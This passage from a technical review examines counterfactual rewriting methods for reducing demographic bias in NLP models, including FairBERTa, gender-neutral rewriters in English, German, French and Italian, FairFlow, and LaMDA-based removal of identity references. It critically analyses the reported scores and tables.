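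The scores seem to cover only the examples that the perturber rewrote. Every SST-2 score in the paper is a multiple of 0.51%, or one in 196, and 196 SST-2 validation examples contained something to rewrite. The fairscore and the label check are therefore both percentages of rewritten examples, so it makes sense to compare them.

The eight models that Qian and colleagues tested have fairscores between 3.2% and 4.8%, averaged over the five tasks. The expert disagreed with 7.2% of the labels, so label errors could be larger than the effect the fairscore is supposed to measure.

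Suppose a test has 1,000 rewrites and the correct label changes in 70 of them. A classifier that is always right would change 70 predictions and get a fairscore of 7%. A classifier with a fairscore of 4% would look fairer, but it would have changed only 40 predictions, so in at least 30 cases it would have given both versions the same answer when the answers should have differed.

Suppose instead that no correct label changes, and all of the expert's disagreements came from errors in the original data. The perfect classifier would score 0, and all 40 changed predictions would be faults. The published check can't distinguish these two situations. To do so, someone would have to label both versions of each text and count a changed prediction as a fault only if the correct label stayed the same.

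QQP has the worst result in the label check, and its fairscore also improved the most. When Qian and colleagues trained classifiers on rewritten QQP data, the fairscore fell by 40% to 58%, for example from 7.60 to 3.22. This training teaches a classifier to give a rewrite the same label as the original. If that label is wrong for some rewrites, part of the improvement comes from learning to repeat the error. The perturber also produced both the training data and the test, so the improvement might be smaller with rewrites from another source.

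The fairscore has two other limitations. It counts only changes in the final answer, so a classifier that goes from 51% to 49% sure of "positive" counts as unfair, while one that drops from 99% to 51% does not. The measure that Garg and colleagues use, the difference between the two scores, would catch the second case. The fairscore also doesn't show which group a classifier favors. A toxicity classifier that wrongly flags comments about a minority gets the same fairscore as one that wrongly flags as many comments about the majority. Qian and colleagues describe this as measuring equality rather than equity.

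### FairBERTa

In the most ambitious use of the perturber, Qian and colleagues rewrote the training text of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They then trained a model of the same design, *FairBERTa*, on the result. They did this with the full 160 gigabytes and with a 16-gigabyte subset of books and Wikipedia. The rewrites replaced the originals, so FairBERTa had the same amount of text as RoBERTa.

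They compared the models on three tests. HolisticBias measures how often a model gives significantly different probabilities to sentences that differ only in how they describe someone. The association tests resemble those Hall Maudslay and colleagues used on word embeddings, and the table gives the percentage of these tests that found a significant bias. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model gives the more stereotyped of two sentences a higher probability, so the ideal score is 50%. Lower is better on the other two tests.

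| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Age, HolisticBias | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Age, CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
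| Association tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

FairBERTa does better in ten of the fourteen comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. It improves on every gender score, which fits with how much of PANDA is about gender. The results for age are mixed, which Qian and colleagues attribute tentatively to the many ways people express age, including with numbers. For race, the larger FairBERTa scores slightly better on HolisticBias, but RoBERTa scores better on CrowS-Pairs. Researchers have found many faulty examples in CrowS-Pairs, so it probably deserves less weight.

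The 16-gigabyte comparison is better controlled because Qian and colleagues trained both models themselves. Its developers released the larger RoBERTa in 2019, so other differences in training could have affected the comparison with that model.

The gains came with no loss of accuracy. The next table gives average scores on six GLUE tasks and average fairscores on five of them, after ordinary fine-tuning (training for a particular task) and after "fairtuning", Qian and colleagues' term for fine-tuning on rewritten examples.

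| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fairtuned | Fairscore, ordinary | Fairscore, fairtuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 83.26 | 82.37 | 4.75 | 4.08 |
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 83.32 | 82.38 | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 84.29 | 83.91 | 4.66 | 3.23 |
| FairBERTa, 160 GB | 84.65 | 84.09 | 3.57 | 3.19 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, FairBERTa is as accurate as RoBERTa and has a lower fairscore. Fairtuning lowers the fairscore further but reduces accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Qian and colleagues describe this as no degradation, which is a little generous, given that all four models lost accuracy. For the larger RoBERTa, fairtuning alone gives a fairscore of 3.23, nearly as low as the 3.19 from retraining from scratch and then fairtuning. The retraining took about three days on 256 graphics processors.

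Some of the fairscores behind these averages are based on very few examples. On SST-2, fairtuning halved the larger FairBERTa's score from 1.02 to 0.51, or from two changed predictions to one. On RTE, it doubled the same model's score from 3.23 to 6.45, or from about four changed predictions to eight. Fairtuning didn't lower the RTE score of any of the four models.

### Later use

Researchers still use FairBERTa as an example of a model with less gender bias. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tests whether methods for explaining a model's predictions work equally well for men and women, using five models that include FairBERTa. It describes FairBERTa's training data as text in which *he* and *she* became *they*. That description is incomplete, since many of the rewrites changed men into women or women into men, and others changed race or age.

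Some newer work uses general language models to do the rewriting. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gave Llama-3-8B, a model with about twenty times as many parameters as the perturber, the instruction "Please swap the gender in the following text, making no other changes." This method needs no training pairs or word list, and anyone can change the instruction to cover another attribute. But the instruction doesn't name a person, so if a text mentions a patient and her husband, it's unclear whether the model should change one of them or both.

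## Training rewriters on machine-made sentence pairs

PANDA took 524 workers five months to produce. It is far cheaper to have a program rewrite millions of sentences and then train a model on the results. The trained model is also simpler to run, because it doesn't need the parser and other tools that the program relies on. The risk is that the model will learn the program's mistakes. In the experiments so far, models have reproduced some of these mistakes but not others, probably depending on how consistently the program makes them.

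### Gender-neutral English

Much of this research removes gender instead of swapping it, so that "he grows up" becomes "they grow up". Sun, Webster and colleagues first wrote a rule-based program for this in *They, Them, Theirs*. The program replaces pronouns and words like *fireman*, and uses a parser to find the verbs that must change. *Her* can become *their* or *them*, so the program generates both versions and keeps the one to which the language model GPT-2 assigns the higher probability.

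They ran the program on 15 million Wikipedia sentences and trained a small sequence-to-sequence model on the output. About 30% of the training pairs matched a sentence without gendered words to an exact copy of itself, which taught the model when to change nothing. Around 70% of the gendered sentences were masculine, so they also swapped the gender in the originals and kept the same neutral targets.

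The main measure was the word error rate, which is the edit distance in words divided by the length of the reference rewrite. On 500 sentences from Twitter, Reddit, news, film quotes and jokes, the error rate was 12.40% for unchanged copies, 0.63% for the rules and 0.99% for the model.

The model fixed some of the rules' errors. In "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", the parser missed the link between *she* and *dances*, so the rules wrote "They sing" but left *dances* unchanged. The model correctly wrote *dance*. But it made new errors, such as "theirjob" for "their job". Nearly half of its mistakes involved spaces, emojis and symbols, which are rare in Wikipedia text.

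Sun and colleagues point out that pronouns and verbs account for nearly three-quarters of the rules' mistakes and less than half of the model's. But the model made more mistakes in total (0.99, against 0.63 for the rules). Three-quarters of 0.63 is 0.47 and half of 0.99 is 0.50, so the model may have made about as many pronoun and verb errors as the rules did.

Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov got a clearer result with *NeuTral Rewriter*. Their rules use a parser to choose between *their* and *them*, and an open-source grammar checker to fix the verbs. They then trained a model of the same design on 2.3 million Reddit sentences that the rules had rewritten. Training took about six hours. The table gives word error rates on three test sets.

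| System | WinoBias+ (3,167 artificial sentences) | OpenSubtitles (500) | Reddit (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 8.76 | 14.09 | 11.02 |
| Rules | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Model trained on the rules' output | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

A manual check found 88 errors in the rules' output and 14 in the model's. Verb agreement errors fell from 36 to 5. The rules sometimes turned "He's worked" into "They are worked", and the model also fixed most errors of this kind.

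Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that their model did better than Sun's because better rules gave it cleaner training pairs. This is plausible, but the rules' error rates are close (0.52% and 0.63%) and were measured on different sentences, because the group couldn't get Sun's test set.

The choice of training text may matter more. Training on Reddit exposes a model to plenty of emojis and messy punctuation. Without its errors on spaces, emojis and symbols, Sun's model would have had an error rate just above 0.5%, lower than that of Sun's rules. Neither group tested the two explanations separately.

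### Which errors carry over

A model can be more accurate than its training data if the errors in the data are irregular. Suppose a program rewrites 1,000 sentences like "She sings and dances" with *they*, and its parser misses the second verb in 100 of them. The training data then contain *dance* 900 times and *dances* 100 times, so the model learns to give *dance* a probability of about 0.9. It outputs the most probable word, so it writes *dance* every time, and the 10% error rate in the data falls to zero in the model's output.

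If the program makes the same mistake in all 1,000 sentences, the model has no correct examples to learn from and repeats the mistake. It can also learn an error that happens only in a certain context, if it can recognise that context. Occasional parsing errors should therefore mostly disappear, but errors caused by a missing word or a bad rule should remain.

A later retest of NeuTral Rewriter fits this account. The original test references included some grammar corrections unrelated to gender. Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, removed those corrections and scored the system's output again. Its error rate on Reddit rose from 0.02% to 0.75%. They had also fixed some annotation errors in the references, but they note that the model itself corrects grammar, which it presumably learned from the grammar checker. Such needless edits could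 affect a fairness test that compares the original with the rewrite.

### Starting from text that people wrote

Amrhein and colleagues kept the rules' errors out of the targets by reversing the process. Sun and Vanmassenhove had used rules to turn ordinary gendered text into neutral text, which is called *forward augmentation*. *Backward augmentation* starts from real sentences that already contain words like *they* or *firefighter* and uses rules to produce gendered versions. The model then learns to turn the artificial gendered sentence into the real one.

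Any mistake a rule makes is now in the input. For example, the reversed rules might turn "They sing and dance" into "He sings and dance". The model then learns to produce a correct sentence from a slightly faulty one, which does little harm. It also matters less that *they* often refers to several people. A rule might wrongly turn a sentence about a choir into one about a man, but the target is still a sentence that somebody wrote.

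In English, the two directions gave nearly the same word error rates when Amrhein and colleagues trained both models themselves:

| Training method | Sun's test set | OpenSubtitles | Reddit | WinoBias+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward augmentation | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Backward augmentation | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

English rules already make few errors, so there was little to gain.

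### German and round-trip translation

The difference should matter more in German, where rules are harder to write. One common gender-fair form puts an asterisk before the feminine ending, so that *Polizisten* ("policemen") becomes "Polizist\*innen". Articles and adjectives must change too. Some nouns are also ambiguous, such as *Leiter*, which can mean "leader" or "ladder". A forward rule must distinguish the two meanings, but a backward rule doesn't have to, because "Leiter\*in" refers only to people.

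Amrhein and colleagues used the bias of translation software instead of handwritten conversion rules. They collected German sentences with gender-fair forms and translated them into English, then back into German. The English translation usually drops the gender, and the software then fills in a masculine form. In a sample of 100 sentences, about 90% of the gender-fair forms became masculine.

Translation changes other words as well, so a merging step restores them:

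1. Take a real sentence containing "Schüler\*in" ("pupil"). The round trip returns *Schüler*, along with a different conjunction and word order.
2. For each gender-fair word in the real sentence, find the most similar word in the round-trip version. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both words. "Schüler\*in" has 10 characters and *Schüler* has 7, all of which match, so the score is 14/17, or 0.82.
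3. If the score is at least 0.6, put the masculine word into the real sentence and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

The result can be ungrammatical, but it is used only as an input. If the program can't match every gender-fair word, it uses the whole round-trip sentence instead.

This process produced 8.8 million pairs. Most of the gender-fair nouns were plural, so the researchers had a German language model write more text with singular ones. They also retrained the translation system to produce feminine forms on request, because the rewriter's inputs would otherwise have been mostly masculine.

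The test set for the rewriter was 1,200 newspaper sentences, balanced between masculine and feminine and between singular and plural. The comparison system was a rule-based program by Diesner-Mayer and Seidel that uses a parser, coreference analysis and a database of inflected words. The table gives word error rates.

| System | All | Feminine | Masculine | Plural | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
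| Unchanged copy | 20.56 | 22.05 | 19.07 | 15.98 | 24.06 |
| Rule-based program | 15.01 | 22.22 | 7.81 | 10.39 | 18.55 |
| Round trip only | 17.95 | 19.76 | 16.13 | 11.04 | 23.22 |
| Round trip with merging | 16.36 | 18.99 | 13.72 | 8.29 | 22.52 |
| Merging, extra singular and feminine data | 13.18 | 13.03 | 13.33 | 4.67 | 19.69 |

The best model beats the rules overall, but this result depends on the mix of sentences. The rules do far better than the model on masculine forms but don't cover feminine forms at all. On these figures, the rules would do better overall if fewer than about 38% of the sentences contained feminine forms. Amrhein and colleagues say masculine forms were prevalent in the newspaper articles before they balanced the sample, so someone converting ordinary German news might do better with the rules, or with the rules for masculine forms and the model for the rest.

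An error rate of 13% is still high, so Amrhein and colleagues tested whether the model's output was useful despite its errors. They showed six paragraphs to 294 volunteers, including 141 women, 82 non-binary people and 55 men. Each volunteer saw every paragraph in one of three versions and rated how far they agreed that it was gender-fair, from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.79, the model's rewrites 2.93 and the human rewrites 3.98, so the model closed about half the gap between the originals and the human rewrites.

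Afterwards, 68% of the volunteers disagreed that they would prefer an error-free text without gender-fair language to a gender-fair one with errors. The researchers had recruited them through groups that oppose gender discrimination, so other German speakers may feel differently. The ratings also measure only whether the text seemed gender-fair, not whether the rewrite kept the rest of the meaning.

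### FairFlow: a word list and training pairs from two words

Backward augmentation needs plenty of real text with the target attribute. Enough exists to train rewriters that swap male and female references, but Amrhein and colleagues used backward augmentation only for gender-fair language. Tokpo and Calders (2024), in *FairFlow*, built a gender swapper with forward augmentation and added a step to repair the target sentences before training.

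The user gives the system one pair of words, such as *she* and *he*. The system then works in four steps.

To find gendered words, the system uses the language model BERT, which turns each occurrence of a word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. A small classifier learns to separate the vectors of *she* from those of *he*. The system applies it to the other words in Wikipedia text and keeps the words that the classifier assigns to one side with high probability. *Actress*, for example, should fall on the *she* side.

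**Generate partners.** An *invertible flow model* is a neural network that transforms a vector in a way that it can exactly undo. Tokpo and Calders train one, T, so that the first few numbers of the transformed vector hold the gender and the rest hold everything else. If g is the gender part and r is the rest, then T(z) = (g, r) for a word's vector z. To find a partner, the system replaces g with the average gender part of the other group's words, written ḡ, and reverses the transformation:

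$$z' = T^{-1}(\bar{g}, r)$$

Suppose the vector for *king* is transformed into (2.1, 0.4, −1.0), where the first number is the gender part, and the female average for that part is −2. The system replaces 2.1 with −2 and transforms the vector back, which should give a vector close to that of *queen*. It does this for many occurrences of *king* and keeps the most frequent partner.

To train T, Tokpo and Calders maximise the likelihood of the original vectors:

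$$\log p(z) = \log p(T(z)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial T(z)}{\partial z} \right|$$

The first term favours transformed vectors that follow a standard bell curve. The second measures how much T stretches the space and prevents T from squeezing all words into the same point. An additional term separates gender from the rest by giving words of the same gender similar values of g.

The system swaps the words in its new list and the first names paired by Hall Maudslay and colleagues. ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that don't belong in a sentence, then marks unlikely words, and the system blanks them out. For example, it would blank out *duchesses* in "The men are duchesses". BART then fills the gaps.

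**Train the rewriter.** Tokpo and Calders fine-tune another copy of BART on the originals and the repaired swaps.

The automatic list contains many sensible pairs, including *herself–himself*, which the older list lacks. But it also pairs *human* with *female*, which would turn "human rights" into "female rights" unless the repair step corrected it. And it pairs *beautiful* with *handsome*, which preserves an association that augmentation should break.

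### How FairFlow compares with word substitution

Tokpo and Calders used three datasets: online biographies, internet comments from Jigsaw, and case facts from the European Court of Human Rights. They measured attribute transfer with a classifier that predicts the gender of a text. In the table, "Manual list" means the word list of Hall Maudslay and colleagues. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to GPT-2.

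| Text | Perplexity: biographies | Perplexity: Jigsaw | Perplexity: court | Transfer (%): biographies | Transfer (%): Jigsaw | Transfer (%): court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 36.1 |
| Word substitution, manual list | 43.5 | 76.4 | 33.7 | 98.6 | 79.0 | 75.1 |
| BART trained on unrepaired swaps | 47.6 | 83.8 | 39.9 | 98.7 | 78.5 | 71.1 |
| FairFlow, manual list | 42.8 | 65.8 | 33.7 | 98.9 | 78.0 | 74.7 |
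| FairFlow, automatic list | 39.9 | 64.0 | 33.3 | 98.5 | 70.7 | 76.5 |

With its automatic list, FairFlow produces rewrites with lower perplexity than word substitution on every dataset, and lower perplexity than the original text on two of them. A faithful rewrite should be about as unusual as its original, so a score below the original's may mean that the model also made other wording more predictable.

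Its clearest loss is on Jigsaw, where attribute transfer falls from 79.0% to 70.7%. The automatic list seems to miss words that matter in internet comments. The repair step is probably not the cause, since FairFlow with the manual list uses the same step and reaches 78.0%. The court figures are hard to interpret because the classifier already assigns the original texts a 36% chance of being the wrong gender.

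Tokpo and Calders then trained classifiers on the augmented data and compared their results on texts about men and texts about women. The *true positive gap* is the difference between the two groups in how often a classifier correctly gives the positive label, such as "toxic". The *false positive gap* is the difference in how often it gives that label wrongly.

| Training data | True positive gap: biographies | True positive gap: Jigsaw | False positive gap: biographies | False positive gap: Jigsaw |
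|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.151 | 0.160 |
| Word substitution, manual list | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| BART trained on unrepaired swaps | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.060 |
| FairFlow, manual list | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| FairFlow, automatic list | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.080 |

Every method removes most of the bias on biographies and at least half of it on Jigsaw. The automatic version does slightly worse than plain word substitution in three of the four columns, while the version with the manual list does better in all four. The repair step therefore seems to help, but the automatic list seems only to save the work of compiling one by hand.

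The differences between methods are small, however. The Jigsaw test set has about 1,000 comments, including roughly 250 toxic comments about each gender, so a gap of 0.005 is about one comment and a gap of 0.040 is about ten. On the court data, the classifier trained on the original text had no gap, and word substitution introduced a gap of 0.030.

FairFlow changes the demographic attribute of everyone in a text, as a word list does. Tokpo and Calders left the perturber out of their comparison because it changes the attribute of only one chosen person or group.

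### What happens without the repair step

Tokpo and Calders found that BART repeated the word list's errors when they trained it on unrepaired swaps. In a biography of a beauty queen, both word substitution and the model trained on its output produced text in which "he" had won Miss Ukraine-Earth. FairFlow changed the title to "Mr Ukraine-Earth". This again fits the idea that models copy regular errors. A list without *Miss* always leaves the word unchanged, so the training data never contains the correct swap.

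The size of the damage is less certain. Tokpo and Calders had run the same test in 2023 on FairFlow's predecessor, which used the same repair step and then discarded any swap that a classifier still assigned to the original gender. During training, a second network penalised output that still expressed that gender. The full system reached a transfer score of 99.0% on biographies. Removing the second network lowered the score only to 98.5%, but training on unrepaired swaps without that network lowered it to 50.9%.

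The 2024 experiment also trained BART on unrepaired swaps, and the model scored 98.7%. The 2023 and 2024 set-ups look almost the same, and neither paper explains why the results differ. The plain swaps scored 98.7% in the 2023 paper, so a model that copied their errors should have scored about as well. Something else probably went wrong in the 2023 training run. Two rows for unrepaired data also repeat the embedding-bias figures of other rows exactly, so the table may contain a copying error.

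The repair step causes errors of its own. In one biography, Amy received a Bachelor of Nursing. Word substitution made this a "Spinster of Nursing", and the 2023 model changed it to "Master of Nursing". The new phrase is fluent and has the right gender, but it gives Amy's male counterpart a higher degree. In other samples, the model turned "I couldn't read" into "I didn't even read" and changed the title of a cookbook. BART fills a gap with words that fit the context, and nothing requires them to match the original. Tokpo and Calders acknowledge that they did no formal human evaluation, so it isn't clear how common such changes are.

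### Rules and models in French

*GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) uses rules for French that make many more errors than the English ones. The rules replace masculine plurals with collective nouns, whose grammatical gender doesn't depend on who is in the group. For example, *les lecteurs assidus financent* ("the avid readers fund") becomes *le lectorat assidu finance* ("the avid readership funds"). The article, adjective and verb change because the new noun is singular.

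They compiled a dictionary of 315 collective nouns and wrote rules to correct the surrounding words. They trained two models, T5 and M2M100, on the rules' output. They also tried three ways of having Claude 3 Opus, a large language model from 2024, do the rewriting. The table gives word error rates on 250 sentences from Wikipedia and 250 from the European Parliament.

| System | Wikipedia | Parliament |
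|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 12.61 | 12.45 |
| Rules | 4.03 | 3.81 |
| T5 trained on the rules' output | 6.73 | 4.26 |
| M2M100 trained on the rules' output | 6.57 | 4.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus, general instruction | 13.87 | 10.71 |
| Claude 3 Opus, given the collective noun | 4.70 | 4.20 |
| Claude 3 Opus, correcting the rules' output | 11.28 | 8.99 |

Neither trained model beat the rules. A manual count found 169 grammatical errors in the rules' output, 163 in M2M100's and 143 in T5's. Only about 75% of the words that the rules reinflected were correct, so the training pairs contained many similar errors, and the models had much less chance than in English to learn the correct forms despite them. The models did fix a few errors, such as a plural verb that the rules left after a collective noun and M2M100 made singular.

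The models also introduced errors by rewriting the whole sentence. T5 couldn't produce the letter *œ*, so *main-d'œuvre* ("labour") became *main-d'uvre*, and M2M100 changed the Russian word *Zemski* to *Nebski*. Such errors may explain why the models fell further behind on Wikipedia, which probably has more unusual names.

Claude's scores depend heavily on the instruction. On the Wikipedia sentences, with only a general instruction, it scored about as badly as leaving the text unchanged. But the references use a particular collective noun, so a different neutral wording counts as an error even if it is good French. When the researchers told Claude which noun to use, it scored close to the rule-based system.

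Asking Claude to correct the rules' output made it much worse. In one case Claude changed *la rébellion cachée* ("the hidden rebellion") back to *les rebelles cachés* ("the hidden rebels"), which is masculine. Any repair step, including FairFlow's, carries the risk that a model making the wording more natural may restore the attribute that the rewrite was supposed to remove.

Collective nouns can also change the meaning. In a passage about a battle, the rules changed a reference to some soldiers into a reference to the whole army, so a reader of the rewrite would no longer know how many people took part.

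### Italian and the question of what to score

Italian writers can avoid marking people's gender by rephrasing, for example by turning *i professori* ("the professors") into *il corpo docente* ("the teaching staff"), or by using a new ending, the schwa, as in *lə professorə*. In *GFG*, Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) built tests for both methods as part of CALAMITA, a large set of Italian benchmarks. The tests use university documents, texts from the European Parliament and sentences written by experts.

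The score for rephrasing is the percentage of outputs that a classifier labels neutral rather than gendered. This avoids the problem with the French references, since any neutral wording can count. But it measures only attribute transfer, so a model that replaced every sentence with "It is raining" would presumably get a perfect score. The schwa test is stricter because it checks particular words, and a second score counts schwas in the wrong place, such as on the word for a table.

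In *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) compared prompted language models with fine-tuned ones and described a trade-off between neutrality and preserving meaning, which a neutrality score alone would not show.

In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) ran the CALAMITA tests on four open-weight models. They recommend detailed measures suited to each task instead of one averaged score.

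In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Negri and colleagues (2025) tested models on translation from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. The models could recognise when a neutral translation was appropriate but couldn't produce one consistently.

### From neutral back to gendered

Neutral rewriting can also help with swapping male and female references. English neutral pronouns have a separate form for each grammatical role, while *her* and *his* each cover two. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* describes a method in which GPT-3.5 first writes a neutral version, and rules then use it to resolve the ambiguous pronouns in the original.

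The neutral version of "Her teacher praised her" is "Their teacher praised them", which shows that the first *her* is possessive and the second is an object. The rules can then change the original to "His teacher praised him". Because they use the neutral version only as a guide, any unrelated change the language model made there doesn't reach the final text.

This protection is valuable because such changes are common. In most of its neutral-rewriting errors in the *GATE X-E* (2024) tests, GPT-3.5 either made unrelated edits or wrongly answered that the sentence needed no rewriting. The method works only when a sentence's gendered words are all pronouns of the same gender. It couldn't rewrite this report's first example, because *waitress* is a gendered noun and the sentence also mentions her brother.

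## Prompting a large language model to remove identity references

In 2022, Fryer and colleagues prompted LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, to rewrite internet comments. They wanted to find harmless comments that a toxicity classifier scores as toxic because they mention a particular group, such as Muslims. LaMDA had to remove every reference to the group while keeping the toxicity label and, as far as possible, the meaning. It didn't have to produce a particular new attribute, so *Muslims* could become *Christians*, *people* or something unrelated to religion.

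They never asked LaMDA to do the opposite and turn a neutral comment into one about a minority, because the model might have added stereotypes or insults.

### From prompt to rewrite

The prompt starts with seven worked examples, written as a conversation because LaMDA's final training was on dialogue. None of them is about identity. One makes a sentence about a doctor scarier, and another moves a man with a bell from a grocery store to a circus. After the examples, the prompt gives the comment to rewrite and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims".

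Prompt examples closer to the task worked worse than general ones. Fryer and colleagues tried seven examples about transgender people, the last two of which mentioned beauty pageants and the New Zealand weightlifter Laurel Hubbard. LaMDA's outputs for 100 comments then contained 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand, but contained neither when the prompt used the general examples.

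LaMDA writes up to 16 candidates for each comment. It draws each token at random from the 40 most probable ones, so the candidates differ. (Greedy decoding, which the perturber uses, would give the same output 16 times.) A program then picks one:

1. Discard obvious failures, such as exact copies, fragments of the prompt and strings of punctuation.
2. Discard candidates unless both their BLEU and their BERTScore against the original are above 0.5. BERTScore compares word vectors, so it gives credit for synonyms.
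3. Discard candidates that a small classifier thinks still refer to the group.
4. Rank the rest by the average of BLEU and BERTScore, and keep the top one.

If nothing survives, the process starts again, up to five times.

### Four questions for the raters

Three of the paper's authors rated the results by answering four questions about each rewrite:

1. Is it fluent and consistent, by the standards of internet comments? A comment about Christians imposing sharia law fails, because sharia belongs to Islam.
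2. Does it refer to the group explicitly, implicitly or not at all? A hijab counts as an implicit reference to Islam.
3. Should it have the same toxicity label as the original?
4. How close is its meaning to the original, from 0 to 4?

The rating guide illustrates the last question with "How would you feel about opening a meeting with a Muslim prayer to Allah?"

| Score | Difference from the original | Example |
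|---|---|---|
| 4 | Only what was necessary to remove the reference | "a prayer" |
| 3 | A similar or neutral substitute | "a Christian prayer to God" |
| 2 | An extra edit, or a change of meaning | "a brief political statement" |
| 1 | Major changes, but some resemblance | "What's all this about meetings and prayers?" |
| 0 | Nothing in common | "By the banks of the Seine." |

A rewrite is "good" if it is fluent, doesn't refer to the group at all, should have the same label as the original text, and scores at least 2 for meaning.

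At least two people rated each rewrite. If they disagreed, a third person rated it without seeing their scores, and the majority answer counted. A majority for "unsure" counted as "no". If all three gave different answers, Fryer and colleagues discarded that rating, except for scores on meaning, which they averaged. Scores of 1, 2 and 4 average 2.3, so a rewrite could pass even though one rater thought it too different from the original to be useful.

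The raters didn't know which method had produced each rewrite, but they could often have guessed, because in the published examples the two word-list methods turn the whole comment into lower case, while the language models keep the capitals. The raters had also designed the LaMDA method, so independent raters would have been better. All three raters were white citizens of Western countries, and Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected which substitutions they considered neutral.

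### Polyjuice and two word-list methods

Fryer and colleagues compared LaMDA with three other methods. Deletion removes every word on a list for the group. Substitution replaces those words with counterparts where possible, such as *mosque* with *church*.

The third is Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 that Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. A user can choose one of eight types of change, such as negation, insertion or deletion, and can put blanks where the change should go. For example, negation turns "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for children". They mostly used the model to propose sentences for people to label. Labelling a pair for textual entailment took a median of 10 seconds, while writing one from scratch had taken people about two minutes in earlier work.

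Fryer and colleagues ran all four methods on 200 internet comments about Islam. The last three columns show how the share of good rewrites depends on the minimum score for meaning.

| Method | Rewrites | Fluent (%) | No reference to Islam (%) | Same label (%) | Good, meaning 4 (%) | Good, meaning 3+ (%) | Good, meaning 2+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 200 | 96.5 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
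| LaMDA | 191 | 95.7 | 71.1 | 96.3 | 14.1 | 39.3 | 62.3 |
| Deletion | 200 | 46.6 | 87.6 | 99.5 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2 | 15.4 | 88.8 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 10.5 |

Substitution has a much higher success rate than LaMDA or Polyjuice by the official definition. LaMDA and Polyjuice sometimes returned nothing, so their success rates are slightly lower when measured over all 200 comments, at 59.5% and 8.5%.

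Substitution had an advantage, though, because its word lists came from the same collection as the test comments. Fryer and colleagues found the words most typical of comments about each group in that collection, then removed irrelevant ones by hand. All 15 words on the Islam list had a Christian counterpart. A list from another source would probably have missed more words.

Polyjuice did badly because none of its eight types of change is a change of topic. Fryer and colleagues gave it 16 attempts per comment. In half of them, they replaced the listed words with blanks, but Polyjuice could fill a blank with another reference to Islam. One commenter complained that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim". Polyjuice kept the first two words, changed the third to "islandic" and replaced *Shocking* at the start of the sentence with *Waving*.

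All of these outputs had passed the attribute classifier, but about 85% of Polyjuice's and 29% of LaMDA's still referred to Islam. The classifier was too weak a filter, and Fryer and colleagues say its threshold needs tuning.

The high scores for keeping the label were easier to achieve because Fryer and colleagues used only comments that at most 10% of earlier annotators had called toxic, and most edits to a harmless comment leave it harmless. They excluded toxic comments because many are toxic only due to a slur, so removing the slur changes the label. This makes sense for finding false alarms, but the results don't show how well LaMDA would rewrite an insult, and the test can't reveal toxic comments that a classifier misses.

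### Close rewrites or varied ones

How LaMDA compares with the other methods depends on the minimum score required for preserving meaning. If only a 4 counts, deletion is best and substitution scores zero, because replacing a word with a counterpart can earn at most a 3. If a 3 is enough, substitution reaches 84.0% and LaMDA 39.3%. Lowering the minimum to 2 adds 23 percentage points for LaMDA and half a percentage point for substitution.

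Those extra 44 rewrites include LaMDA's more unusual substitutions. It turned a comment that some people "are born transgender" into one that some people "are born left-handed", a change that keeps the point about inborn traits and that no word list would make. LaMDA also turned a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes. The result is fluent and no longer mentions Islam, but it also changes the gender, so it is a poor test of how a classifier treats religion.

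Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off between staying close to the original and producing varied outputs. They had several models alter 300 sentences and measured how much each model's outputs overlapped with one another and how much their grammatical structure differed from the original.

| Model | Overlap between outputs (lower is more varied) | Structural change (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
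| RoBERTa, replacing single words | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| Polyjuice | 0.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 0.18 | 6.35 |
| T5, filling in phrases | 0.12 | 3.50 |

The model whose outputs stay closest to the original sentence also produces the least varied outputs. This trade-off doesn't always hold, since T5's outputs are both closer and more varied than those of plain GPT-2, which is given only the start of the sentence. Filters can make the trade-off worse. Polyjuice discards an output if GPT-2 assigns it a much lower probability than the original, and Wu and colleagues warn that a stricter limit would also remove surprising but fluent changes.

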